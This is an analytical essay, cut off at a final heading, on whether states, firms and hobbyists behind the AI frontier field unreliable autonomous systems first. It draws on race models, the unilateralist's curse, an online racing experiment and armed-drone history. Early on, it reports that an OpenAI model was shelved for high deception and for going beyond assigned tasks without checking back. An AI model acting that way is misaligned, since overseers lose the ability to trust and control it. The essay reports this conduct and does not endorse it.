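# First use of immature autonomous AI by actors behind the frontier

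## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Autonomous AI systems carry out tasks, including attacks by some weapons, with little or no human direction. They can fail in ways their makers did not foresee, so the companies and armed forces with the most capable versions sometimes hold them back. Analysts disagree about what this restraint achieves. It may keep an unreliable system out of use until its makers have fixed it. Or someone poorer, more desperate or less careful may field a similar system anyway, in which case restraint changes who uses one first but doesn't delay that first use.

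Two episodes from 2026 make the second view appealing. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to the model's high levels of deception and its willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. The model had also become more persistent at finishing tasks, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Such persistence is useful, but it becomes a problem when a task needs permission that nobody has given.

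By February of the same year, hobbyists were already running OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to its user's messaging accounts and software tools. OpenClaw is a *software agent*, a program built on a language model that takes actions on computers over many steps with little supervision. The project's security guide described it as "both a product and an experiment" and stated that no "perfectly secure" setup existed (OpenClaw, 2026). People installed it anyway, and Seri, of the security firm Zafran, advised them to experiment as though handling a highly explosive material in a chemistry lab (Fortune, 2026).

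A leading laboratory held back an unreliable agent, and amateurs ran one anyway. This supports the gloomier view much less than it seems to. The amateurs started at least seven months before OpenAI's decision, so they cannot have acted in response to it. Their program, OpenClaw, also runs on models from the leading laboratories, so it was made useful by those laboratories' releases, not their refusals. OpenAI also already had its own agent on the market, ChatGPT Agent. Trend Micro, a security company, compared the two products and found that OpenClaw had many of the same risks it had already identified in ChatGPT Agent.

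### Being behind, being poor and being reckless

A *frontier actor* is a laboratory or military with the most capable AI systems of its time. A *laggard* is a state, company, armed group or individual behind the frontier in capability or resources. Being behind in capability, being poor and being reckless are different properties, and many actors have one without the others.

Actors behind the frontier differ in their resources, their access to frontier models and their caution. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, names Google, SpaceXAI and Meta as the trailing companies and thinks they have huge incentives to "blast through safety concerns". All three have plenty of money. A hobbyist using OpenClaw is in nearly the opposite position, with few resources but access to a frontier laboratory's model. Ordinary businesses are also behind the laboratories in AI, but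 most are careful about it. Seri expected them to adopt OpenClaw much more slowly than individuals would because it was so hard to control.

Leading actors can also show *risk tolerance*, meaning readiness to accept a given chance of failure or harm. The US military, a leader in aircraft, lost 30 service members in four crashes while developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, and continued the program. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, reports that schedule pressure led the program to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. The same hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The military still seems to hurry. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) describes an "AI-first" approach at the Department of Defense and a wider push to lift "cumbersome" regulations.

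An actor that is behind can also produce a dangerous system without knowingly accepting the risk, because it does not know how large the risk is. According to a chapter on autonomous systems from Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, governments and militaries may lack the expertise to avoid unsafe systems as engineers move to commercial firms.

An *immature system* is one that somebody uses in earnest before its failure rate under real conditions is known, or before that rate is acceptable to its makers. Scharre notes that accident rates may be well known for mature technologies but are unknown for those still in development. The Osprey was immature for the first reason, since the Defense Department did not go ahead with it expecting 30 deaths. GPT-6.1 Astra would have been immature for the second reason if OpenAI had shipped it, because the company had seen the test results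 and found them unacceptable. A system is not immature just because outsiders disapprove of it, since critics can object to a weapon that works exactly as its designers intended.

*Frontier caution* is a decision by a frontier actor to delay, limit or refuse a deployment because the system is unsafe or unreliable. Large organizations are slow for many reasons, so delay alone is not evidence of caution. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from initial conception to first operational deployment, yet the program was still careless because, as Scharre notes, the plane went into production before its first test flight. Refusing on moral grounds is not frontier caution either. Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and dropped the pledge in February 2025, a reversal that *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) groups with similar ones at OpenAI and Meta. The pledge concerned what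 the technology was for, not how often it failed, though it may have left an opening for others much as frontier caution would.

Military reluctance is harder to classify. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* observes that militaries are often conservative about new capabilities, and that their choices about AI depend on how much confidence they have in the capabilities they already have. Declining a system counts as caution if the military doubts the system's reliability, but not if its pilots dislike being replaced. An outsider will often struggle to tell which reason applied.

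### Degrees of human control

The *first deployer* is the first actor to use a kind of system for its real purpose, as opposed to inventing, testing or displaying it. For weapons, the kind depends mostly on what is left for a person to do. With a small armed drone searching for a vehicle, for example, the tightest control requires a person to choose the vehicle and order the attack. Specialists call this keeping a "human in the loop", which Erskine and Miller, writing about nuclear weapons, explain as a rule that no action occurs without human intervention. Under looser control, the drone finds the vehicle and starts the attack by itself while a person watches and can call it off. If the person is distracted or too slow, the attack goes ahead. Under the loosest control, somebody launches the drone and nobody takes any further part.

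An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This includes a drone that attacks unless someone vetoes it, as well as a drone that nobody supervises. It excludes a drone that only has *terminal guidance*, which is software that steers it over the last part of its flight to a target a person has already marked. The two can look identical from the ground, and a video of a drone striking a truck with no pilot at the controls does not show whether a person or the software chose the truck.

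Humans can also have less control in practice than they do formally. Erskine and Miller describe automation bias, the human tendency to trust and follow a computer's output. An officer who approves every suggested target within seconds formally chooses each one, but may simply be deferring to the computer.

Who counts as first depends on these distinctions. Scharre mentions that militaries already automate the close defense of ships, bases and vehicles against rockets and missiles, where a human would react too slowly. If the category is "weapons that select and attack targets", those defenses count and came before cheap drones. If it is "small drones that hunt vehicles on their own", the defenses don't count and the answer may change. Either category is defensible, provided it is chosen before seeing which one gives the preferred answer.

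### Three claims in one

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has adopted the gloomier view in its own safety policy. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops that commitment on the grounds that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes the worry as less responsible actors taking the lead. It also reports a second rationale, that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level.

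Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model where it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It separately promises to match competitors if they can all show strong safety measures, and it remains free to pause in other circumstances. Because Anthropic sells AI models, it has an obvious interest in arguing against pausing alone. That does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to ask for cases, and Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Its argument also concerns rival frontier developers, so extending it to hobbyists, poor states and armed groups requires separate evidence.

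The view bundles together three claims:

- Order: laggards deploy first.
- Cause: they do so because frontier actors held back.
- Timing: total real-world deployment is therefore no slower than it would have been without the restraint.

People who seem to agree with the claim are often asserting different parts of it. The US National Security Commission on AI, which Scharre quotes, predicted that Russia and China would probably field AI systems with less rigorous testing than American ones. That could come true even if the United States went first, so the prediction does not assert even the order claim. Jackson's worry that competitors might exploit OpenAI's delay is closer to the cause claim. Anthropic's phrase about setting the pace is about timing.

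The claim about order is the easiest to test. A dated, documented use by a laggard supports it if no frontier actor had already used the same kind of system for its real purpose. If one had, the claim is false for that kind of system. The main difficulty is secrecy, because a laboratory or military may have used a system privately for years, and a later disclosure can reverse the conclusion.

The causal claim requires evidence of a decision and a response, not just a sequence of dates. A frontier actor must have had the system, or been readily able to build it, and held it back for safety reasons. The laggard must then have taken up customers, engineers or a military role that this decision left free. Jackson reports something similar after the Astra announcement, when users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, although Anthropic is hardly a laggard. The claim fails for a given case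 if the laggard had already started, if it had sufficient reasons of its own, such as a war, or if no more capable actor had held back.

The claim that laggards mainly fill gaps left by caution at the frontier fails if frontier releases drive laggards forward. Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, in January 2026, when OpenClaw was already available. If the claim is right, Cowork should have drawn people away from OpenClaw. According to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026), the attention Cowork received drew more users to OpenClaw. This is weak evidence against the claim, since it comes from one news report about a few weeks in one market.

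The claim about timing, that restraint by a leading laboratory does little to delay use, matters most for policy. It is also the hardest to establish, because it concerns the total amount of use and compares it with what would have happened without the restraint. Suppose a laboratory could release an agent to a million people in January but waits until December, and in March ten thousand hobbyists begin running a rough equivalent. The hobbyists are first, and they may even have started because the laboratory's product was missing. Yet nobody used such an agent for two months, and if the number of hobbyists stays level, use from March to December is one hundredth of what it would have been, so the restraint delayed nearly all the use it could have. To support the timing claim, use among laggards would have to grow quickly to something like a million people.

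A laggard can also produce the same result while its own use stays small, if that use leads a frontier actor to abandon its caution. Axios reports that excitement over OpenClaw led Anthropic, Nvidia and Perplexity to fast-track their own agents. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, raised the military version in 2016 when he asked how the United States would respond if competitors let machines decide faster, even if they decided badly. Evidence for this route would be a frontier actor that had been holding back, saw a laggard go first, and then released its own system sooner than it had intended. Speeding up doesn't count if the frontier actor was never holding back.

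A case can support the order claim without supporting the cause or timing claims. A laggard may go first because the leaders were slow or uninterested, or because they had no war to fight. None of these reasons involves caution, so the cause claim doesn't apply. Neither does the timing claim, because caution produced no delay to cancel.

### What to ask of each case

Five questions bring out which of the claims a case bears on.

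1. Who was first to use this kind of system for its real purpose, with the kind fixed in advance?
2. How far behind the frontier was that actor, and was it behind in capability, in resources or in both?
3. How reliable did the actor know the system to be when it started using it?
4. Had anyone more capable refrained, and was unreliability the reason?
5. What harm followed, and to whom?

The fourth question matters most, but evidence on it tends to be scarcest because organizations announce what they deploy more readily than what they decline to deploy. OpenAI's public statement about Astra is useful partly for that reason.

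The fifth belongs to none of the three claims, but it affects how much they matter. Fortune reports that the researcher Shea-Blymyer thinks it is good that OpenClaw spread among hobbyists first: "We will learn a lot about the ecosystem". An amateur whose agent deletes the wrong files has mostly harmed himself, and larger organizations can learn from his mistake before they try the same thing. When an armed drone fails, it harms people who never agreed to take that risk. Some harms may not show up in any single case. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that weapons which spare the attacker's soldiers will make wars more frequent, an effect that counting the casualties from one strike would not capture.

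## Why an actor that is behind may accept an unreliable system

A system that is too unreliable for a leading military can still be worth using for its weaker enemy. Suppose that with proven methods, the much weaker side in a war wins 10% of the time, the stronger side wins 80% of the time, and otherwise neither wins. Either side could instead rely on a new system, such as a drone that picks its own targets, which works only 30% of the time. The weaker side would have a 60% chance of winning if the system works and no chance if it fails. The stronger side has plenty of other weapons, so its chance would be 95% if the system works and still 60% if it fails.

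| Chance of winning | Proven methods | New system works (30%) | New system fails (70%) | New system overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker side | 10% | 60% | 0% | 18% |
| Stronger side | 80% | 95% | 60% | 70.5% |

The weaker side gains 8 percentage points by using the unreliable system, while the stronger side would lose 9.5. Both sides want the same thing and know exactly how unreliable the system is. They choose differently because, if the system fails, the weaker side loses only the 10% chance it started with, while the stronger side loses 20 percentage points.

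With the other figures fixed, the weaker side gains once the system works more than about 17% of the time, while the stronger side gains only above 57%. If engineers improve the system gradually, only the weaker side will want it for a period, which is a reason to expect laggards to deploy first. The weaker side takes the risk because its prospects are poor, and it would do so even if the stronger side had never heard of the system, so this is not a reason to think that caution at the frontier causes laggards to deploy first.

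These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 60%. If a working system gave the weaker side only a 30% chance of winning, its overall chance would be 9%, lower than with proven methods. So the gamble makes sense for a laggard only if the system gives it a good enough chance of winning when it works. The laggard must also be able to field the system, which depends on its *adoption capacity*, its ability to provide the money and make the organizational changes needed to use an innovation effectively.

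The calculation so far assumes that the weaker side loses only its chance of victory when the system fails. If every failure also causes an accident, such as an attack on a bus, the weaker side's 8-point gain disappears once its average loss from an accident exceeds about 11% of the value of victory, because failures happen 70% of the time. If only one failure in ten causes an accident, the gamble is worthwhile until that loss reaches about 114% of the value of victory.

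The weaker side will also accept worse accidents if much of the harm falls on people it doesn't care about. In the earlier case where every failure causes an accident, if three-quarters of the harm falls on such people, the weaker side will tolerate accidents four times as bad, with total harm of up to 46% of the value of victory.

### Hostile laggards and cautious ones

Real opponents respond to each other and can wait for a technology to improve. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), presents a formal model with both features. Two states race to be the first to use a risky technology successfully, and the winner gets a decisive political or military advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which its rival can see. In every period, each state decides whether to wait or to *implement*, meaning to build the technology and try to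 use it. A state that implements can use the most capable version its knowledge allows, or a less capable version that it understands better. At the end of each period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster, which gives states at lower levels a reason to wait.

Below that level, an attempt can bring victory, cause a disaster or achieve nothing, in which case the race continues. The risk of disaster is highest when a state uses the most capable version it can build, and lower when a state with level-2 knowledge uses the level-1 version. Victory is worth 0 to the winner, and a disaster is worth −1 to both states. Losing is worth −*e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between the two states, which measures from 0 to 1 how bad it is for the rival to win. Because *e* is below 1, even bitter enemies in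 this model would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

A simple example shows why a laggard might gamble on an unreliable system. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits, and that one attempt with its level-1 technology would give it a 40% chance of winning and a 10% chance of disaster. Waiting is worth −*e*, where *e* is enmity. The attempt is worth −0.1 for the risk of disaster and −0.5*e* for the 50% chance that nothing happens and the rival then wins, so it is better than waiting when enmity is above 0.2. If the laggard's technology gave it only a 5% chance of winning, with the same risk of disaster, enmity would have to be above about 0.67.

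In the full model, the laggard might catch up, but its choice still depends largely on enmity and on how well its inferior technology works. A laggard that is too far behind to have much chance gives up, at least until it has caught up. So does one that doesn't greatly mind losing. Stafford and colleagues doubt, for example, that Britain would sacrifice safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, but they think Russia might. A laggard is dangerous when it is hostile and capable enough to have a decent chance if it cuts corners on safety.

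When a laggard of this kind catches up, it may become more careful, because it can now get the same performance from a version it understands better. A level race can then be safer than one with a clear leader. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, catching up instead draws the laggard into a contest it had been staying out of, which raises the total risk. These results describe the safest *equilibrium*, meaning the least dangerous pair of strategies that neither state would want to abandon on its own, so real outcomes may be more dangerous.

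In the equilibria where the laggard gambles, the leader also uses the technology, sometimes in its most capable version. One of the leader's motives is to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

The leader's caution does affect who gets the first chance to win, which goes to the state using the more capable version. If the leader settles for its safer level-1 version while the laggard uses the best it has, the two versions are equally capable, and a coin toss decides who gets the first chance. A leader that waits altogether gives the laggard time to catch up. The leader may accept this if it expects both states to behave moderately once they are level.

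Most failures of drones and software agents will not be disasters for both sides, so Stafford and colleagues also consider accidents that mainly hurt the state responsible. Their example is the rapid American shift from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. With such private risks, a leader no longer has a reason to pre-empt a reckless rival, but the main results still hold, including that a capable, hostile laggard cuts corners.

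### When safety improvements backfire

Making a technology safer reduces the risk of each use, but it can also lead more actors to use it. Stafford and colleagues call this *risk compensation*, and in their model it can be strong enough to raise the total risk of disaster.

In one numerical example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts a level behind the other. If the most capable version carries a risk of disaster above about 20% per attempt, there is an equilibrium in which neither state ever uses it. They wait, and if the laggard catches up, they use the safer version, which carries a 5% risk. If the risk is between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but both states use the most capable version they can once they are level. Below about 17%, both use the most capable version they can at every stage. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% can therefore make disaster more likely, because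 both states then use a version they would otherwise have avoided.

Further improvements from 16% do help, because the states are already as reckless as they can be. Safety work is also more likely to help when enmity is high, because bitter enemies will already be using dangerous versions that friendlier rivals would not use.

In 2022, Stafford and colleagues applied this to autonomous weapons. They thought that the major powers had not fielded fully autonomous weapons because they feared horrific mistakes, and that partial advances in safety might persuade governments to go ahead while substantial risks remained. On this reasoning, better software for avoiding civilians would reduce harm if given to an army that already used such weapons, but might increase it if given to one that was hesitating. A leader could instead offer a laggard other technical knowledge in return for a promise to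 forgo the dangerous technology, an arrangement that *The IAEA Solution* analyzes.

### Knowing where rivals stand

An actor that is behind can also affect safety without deploying anything, by making the leader hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level, so a winner that chose a safety level of 0.75 has a 25% chance of causing one.

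This race becomes more dangerous when the teams know more about their capabilities. For two teams with the highest possible enmity and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the risk of disaster is zero if neither knows even its own capability, because both choose complete safety. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both know both capabilities. In this last case, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. A team with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster.

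When teams know only their own capabilities, the weaker ones choose less safety, much as the worked example suggests. With two teams at maximum enmity, a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25, and a team with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75. But the more capable team always deploys first in this model, however reckless the laggard is, so the model cannot help explain cases in which a laggard deployed first.

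*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) removes this restriction by adding luck. In its model, a parameter called *decisiveness* determines how reliably better performance wins. A state whose performance is half a unit below its rival's wins about 38% of the time when decisiveness is 1, but less than 1% of the time when it is 10. Decisiveness is likely to be low when researchers must search through many ideas to find one that works, and high when a new technology is a modest variation on an old one.

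Luck also affects whether information makes a race safer. States that can see each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or discover that they are close and drastically reduce safety in order to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the calming effect is larger except when decisiveness is high, meaning that luck matters little, so public knowledge is usually safer than each state knowing only its own capability. They also find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, since a small lead then greatly increases the chance of winning. This is a reason to treat early deployment by laggards and reckless racing as separate problems, because a laggard has its best chance of winning when luck matters a lot, which is also when cutting corners helps it least.

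An actor can also wrongly believe that it is behind. The United States built the atomic bomb without knowing how far Germany's bomb program had progressed. Albert Einstein, whom Emery-Xu and colleagues quote, later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. A frontier actor that overestimates its rivals may therefore take the same risks as an actor that is actually behind.

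### One misjudgment among many

None of these models describes a hobbyist who runs a software agent at home, because he is not racing anyone for a decisive advantage. Another argument applies to him, and it requires neither rivalry nor desperation. Suppose several well-meaning actors could each deploy a system that would do more harm than good. Each decides independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that deployment is worthwhile. The system stays out of use only if all of them judge correctly.

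The chance that at least one of *n* actors deploys by mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is each actor's chance of making that mistake. If *p* is 10%, the chance is 41% for five actors, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia, which any one of many people could have done. Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm.

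Under the unilateralist's curse, actors behind the frontier are likely to deploy first even if they are no more careless than anyone else, because there are more of them. Suppose two actors are at the frontier and eighteen are behind it, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to deploy. The first to make the mistake will be one of the eighteen 90% of the time. If the two frontier actors refused to deploy, the chance that somebody does so would fall only from 88% to 85%. This is probably the best theoretical argument that restraint at the frontier achieves little, but it assumes that all twenty actors can deploy the system. If only the two frontier actors could build it, their refusal would prevent deployment.

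It also assumes that their errors are independent, and often they won't be. Twenty companies may trust the same flawed safety test, or build on the same *open-weight model*, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. If their judgments always matched, the chance that at least one deployed would be 10% whether there were twenty companies or two hundred, but if one deployed, they all would. Actors also watch each other, so a public failure by the first deployer could discourage the others, and an apparent success could encourage them. The chance of error surely varies too, since an actor short of engineers is more likely to misjudge a system than the laboratory that built it.

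Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the actors could share their evidence or take a vote. They also suggest that an actor that cannot consult the others could demand a more favorable estimate before it goes ahead, because it may just be the most optimistic member of the group. In one of their calculations, a lone actor should proceed if its estimate of the benefit is above zero, but when there are four actors, each should proceed only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

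These remedies work on people who are mistaken about the common good, but they would not change the weaker side's decision in the worked example. That side has correctly concluded that the system helps it to win, and it would make the same decision with better evidence about the system's reliability.

Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history does not clearly support their advice, because people who acted alone have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed the hopelessness of the American position in Vietnam, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online critique, emphasizes this admission. One possible answer is that people remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures. Either way, the formula applies only to harmful deployments, so someone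 must first establish that a deployment is harmful.

### An experiment on falling behind

Models of this kind describe what calculating actors would do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied human behaviour in an experiment where participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

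Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, while each round paid at most 2.4. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The researchers registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected players who faced a maximum risk of 90% to choose Unsafe less often than players who faced 60%, and they expected players' general attitudes to risk to predict their choices. They measured those attitudes by offering six gambles that ranged from a certain 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. But among the 338 participants in the main analysis, both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, and players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers later added a group that faced a maximum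 risk of 10%, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. So players did respond to risk, but they treated 60% and 90% similarly.

The finding in the title is fragile. It came from exploratory analysis, which the researchers turned to partly because their predictions had failed. They ran two full versions of their statistical model, one of which accounted for each player's first move. In both, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, but the effect was statistically significant at the 5% level only in the version that included the first move (*p* = 0.048, compared with *p* = 0.113 in the other). When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates were reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. Simpler versions of the model, which averaged over these situations,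 also showed a weak tendency in that direction.

The game's rules also make the result harder to interpret. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could choose Unsafe at no risk and collect more money in every round. Players who were behind would then choose Unsafe more often even if they felt no pressure to catch up. Real actors that are behind rarely have this protection. An army whose drone hits its own troops, for example, suffers the loss whether or not it was winning.

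Players' choices were more clearly associated with what their opponents had done. In the two full versions, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. This result is also uncertain, because it narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057) in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as causes. If the pattern is real, it would matter as much for frontier actors as for those behind them, since one company's unsafe choices would lead its rivals to make them too.

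Risk attitudes predicted nothing in the experiment, though a null result from a twenty-minute online game with a bonus of at most £5 cannot settle much. The result is still a reason to be careful with the word "risk-tolerant". Calling an actor risk-tolerant because it fields an unreliable system, and then explaining that choice by its risk tolerance, is circular. In the worked example, the weaker side accepts a 70% chance of failure that the stronger side refuses, but each would make the other's choice if their positions were swapped.

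"Risk-tolerant" is an adequate description of what an actor accepts in its current position. Saying that the actor is inclined to take risks whatever its position requires more evidence, such as that it took risks others in the same position did not, or kept taking them after its position improved. The American military's persistence with the V-22 Osprey is a better candidate for this kind of evidence than most decisions by laggards, because the United States was far ahead in military aircraft and had less need to hurry.

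### Nuclear states that doubt their ability to retaliate

Nuclear weapons are a hard test for the idea that weakness encourages gambling. An accident could destroy the country that caused it, so the gamble should not be worthwhile even for the weaker side. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an incoming American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. If he had trusted the system, a nuclear war could easily have followed.

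Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that some states may be tempted to use automation even if it is unreliable. A nuclear state relies on its *second-strike capability*, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The more confident it is of that ability, the less reason it has to accept automation that is fast but unreliable. A state that expects to lose its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of a war may decide that an unreliable way of retaliating is better than none.

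Horowitz suggests that this could explain why Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers, while the United States chose not to pursue an uncrewed nuclear bomber. He thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also find automation relatively tempting. He offers this as a prediction and says AI has entered nuclear forces too recently for anyone to test it.

The Soviet Union's Cold War Perimeter system is an example of the kind of automation that might appeal to such a state, although it did not use AI. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it would alert the Soviet General Staff and wait for a response. If none came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets that transmitted the order to strike the United States. A state would have little use for such a system unless it feared that its leaders might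 be killed before they could order a strike.

Perimeter is poor evidence that insecurity leads to automation, and Horowitz uses it only to illustrate the dangers of letting machines make decisions about nuclear attacks. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. The United States also automated the delivery of launch orders to commanders in the field, though a person had to activate the system first.

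Horowitz also raises a rival explanation. Autocratic rulers often distrust their own soldiers, and automation reduces the number of people who could disobey an order to launch. Russia and North Korea are autocracies, so if either automates its nuclear forces, its rulers may fear their own officers more than an American first strike.

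## Armed drones from 2001 to 2021

Armed drones provide the longest test of the claim so far. People steered nearly all of those flown between 2001 and 2021, so they are only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons. But they were new, many were unreliable, and the United States refused to sell them to most of the states that wanted them. Enough time has passed to see who used them first and what the states that were refused did instead.

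### The first strikes

Israel and the United States led the development of modern military drones from the 1970s. In *How to become a first mover?*, Weiss (2017) argues that security threats made both states want drones, but that neither could have succeeded without the technical capacity to build them. Israel's need was more urgent because Egyptian and Syrian missiles had shot down many of its aircraft in 1973. In 1982, it used small drones to help find and destroy Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon. Israel was ahead of the United States for a while, although Weiss notes that its programs were tiny compared with the American ones.

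The American armed forces were slow to adopt drones after the Vietnam War because few officers championed them and the aircraft already in service had many defenders. Safety had little to do with the delay. The Predator, a propeller-driven surveillance drone, descended from designs by Abraham Karem, an engineer who had moved from Israel to California. In early 2001 the US Air Force test-fired Hellfire missiles from one. Officials spent that summer arguing over who should control the armed version, while engineers were still adapting the missile. The attacks of September 11 ended the argument, and a Predator fired a missile in Afghanistan on October 7, the first night of the American campaign.

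That autumn the Pentagon's testing office judged the Predator neither effective nor suitable for operations. The world's leading military was the first to deploy a modern armed drone, and the system was immature by its own testers' standards.

Iran, though behind the United States in drone technology, may have been the first of the two to fire a weapon from a drone in battle, by more than a decade. By some accounts it fired rockets from a small drone, the Mohajer, during its war with Iraq in the 1980s. The United States was the first to use a drone that could circle for many hours while its crew watched a target and then struck it. This section uses "armed drone" to mean that kind, which other states spent the next twenty years trying to acquire.

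Israel probably began striking from drones within a few years of the Americans, but its military censor stopped Israeli journalists from reporting this until 2022. Britain followed in 2008 with Reapers, the Predator's larger successors, bought from the United States. Large armed drones therefore do not fit the claim that actors behind the frontier go first. The leading states used them first, and poorer states later copied a weapon whose value the leaders had already demonstrated.

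### Export limits and the buyers they turned away

The leaders did hold back on selling the drones to others. In 1987, seven industrial countries founded the *Missile Technology Control Regime*, a voluntary agreement to restrict exports of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Its rules also cover drones, because they too can carry heavy loads a long way without a pilot. The strictest rules apply to any system that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometers, as the Reaper can. Members are supposed to start from a "strong presumption" against exporting such systems.

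American governments also worried about how some buyers would treat their neighbors or their own citizens. The United States sold armed drones to Britain and later to a few other close allies, but turned down Jordan and offered the United Arab Emirates only an unarmed Predator.

China does not belong to the regime. Chinese companies sold armed drones to Jordan, the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Nigeria. Before 2011, the United States, Britain and Israel were the only states known to operate modern armed drones. By 2019 more than a dozen others had them, most often from China.

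This episode resembles the claim about cause, in that the United States held back from selling and its would-be customers bought from a less selective seller. But the United States had doubts about the buyers, and it was flying the same drones every day with no thought of giving them up, so this is not a case of frontier caution. The episode does show that a leading supplier's restraint can redirect demand when another supplier can meet it.

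The drone case is weaker evidence for the claim about timing. About ten years passed between the first Predator strike and the start of large-scale Chinese exports, during which would-be buyers mostly went without armed drones. Export limits probably explain part of the delay, but not all of it, since the American military wanted most of the early Predators for itself and some states had not yet decided that they needed armed drones.

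The Chinese drones were also worse than the American ones they replaced. Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale in 2019, only a few years after buying them. That year an American inspector general reported that Iraq could fly only one of its ten or more. Chinese sales therefore made up for American refusals less fully than a count of countries that own armed drones would suggest.

Turkey, a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, asked the United States for armed drones, but members of Congress objected, and Turkish companies built their own. The best known, the Bayraktar TB2, carries far less than 500 kilograms, so the regime's strictest export rules do not apply to it. Turkey was using it against Kurdish militants by 2016 and later supplied it to Qatar, Ukraine, Libya's government and Azerbaijan. The American refusal may have sped up Turkey's drone development, although a country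 with its ambitions in arms manufacturing would probably have wanted its own drone anyway.

American officials complained for years that China was taking their country's customers, and the competition then changed American policy. In 2020 the United States stopped applying the strictest export rules to drones that fly slower than 800 kilometers per hour, which include the Reaper. In 2025 it announced that it would judge sales of large drones more like sales of crewed aircraft.

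Azerbaijan's war with Armenia in the autumn of 2020 made the new suppliers famous. Azerbaijan used Turkish TB2s and Israeli *loitering munitions*, drones that wait over an area and then dive into a target, and in six weeks it recovered much of the territory it had lost in the 1990s. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* (O'Neill, 2024), a study for the British defense institute RUSI, cites the war as an example of a small state's willingness to use relatively untested technology. But the TB2 had already been used in combat in Syria and Libya, and Azerbaijan had used the Harop, one of its Israeli loitering munitions, in 2016.

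That 2016 strike was the first known combat use of the Harop, so the customer seems to have used it in combat before Israel, its inventor. The exception is narrow because, according to O'Neill, a person controls the Harop's attack, and because Israel had no evident objection to using the weapon. Israel may have had less occasion to use it, or may have used it in secret.

### Grenades from hobby drones

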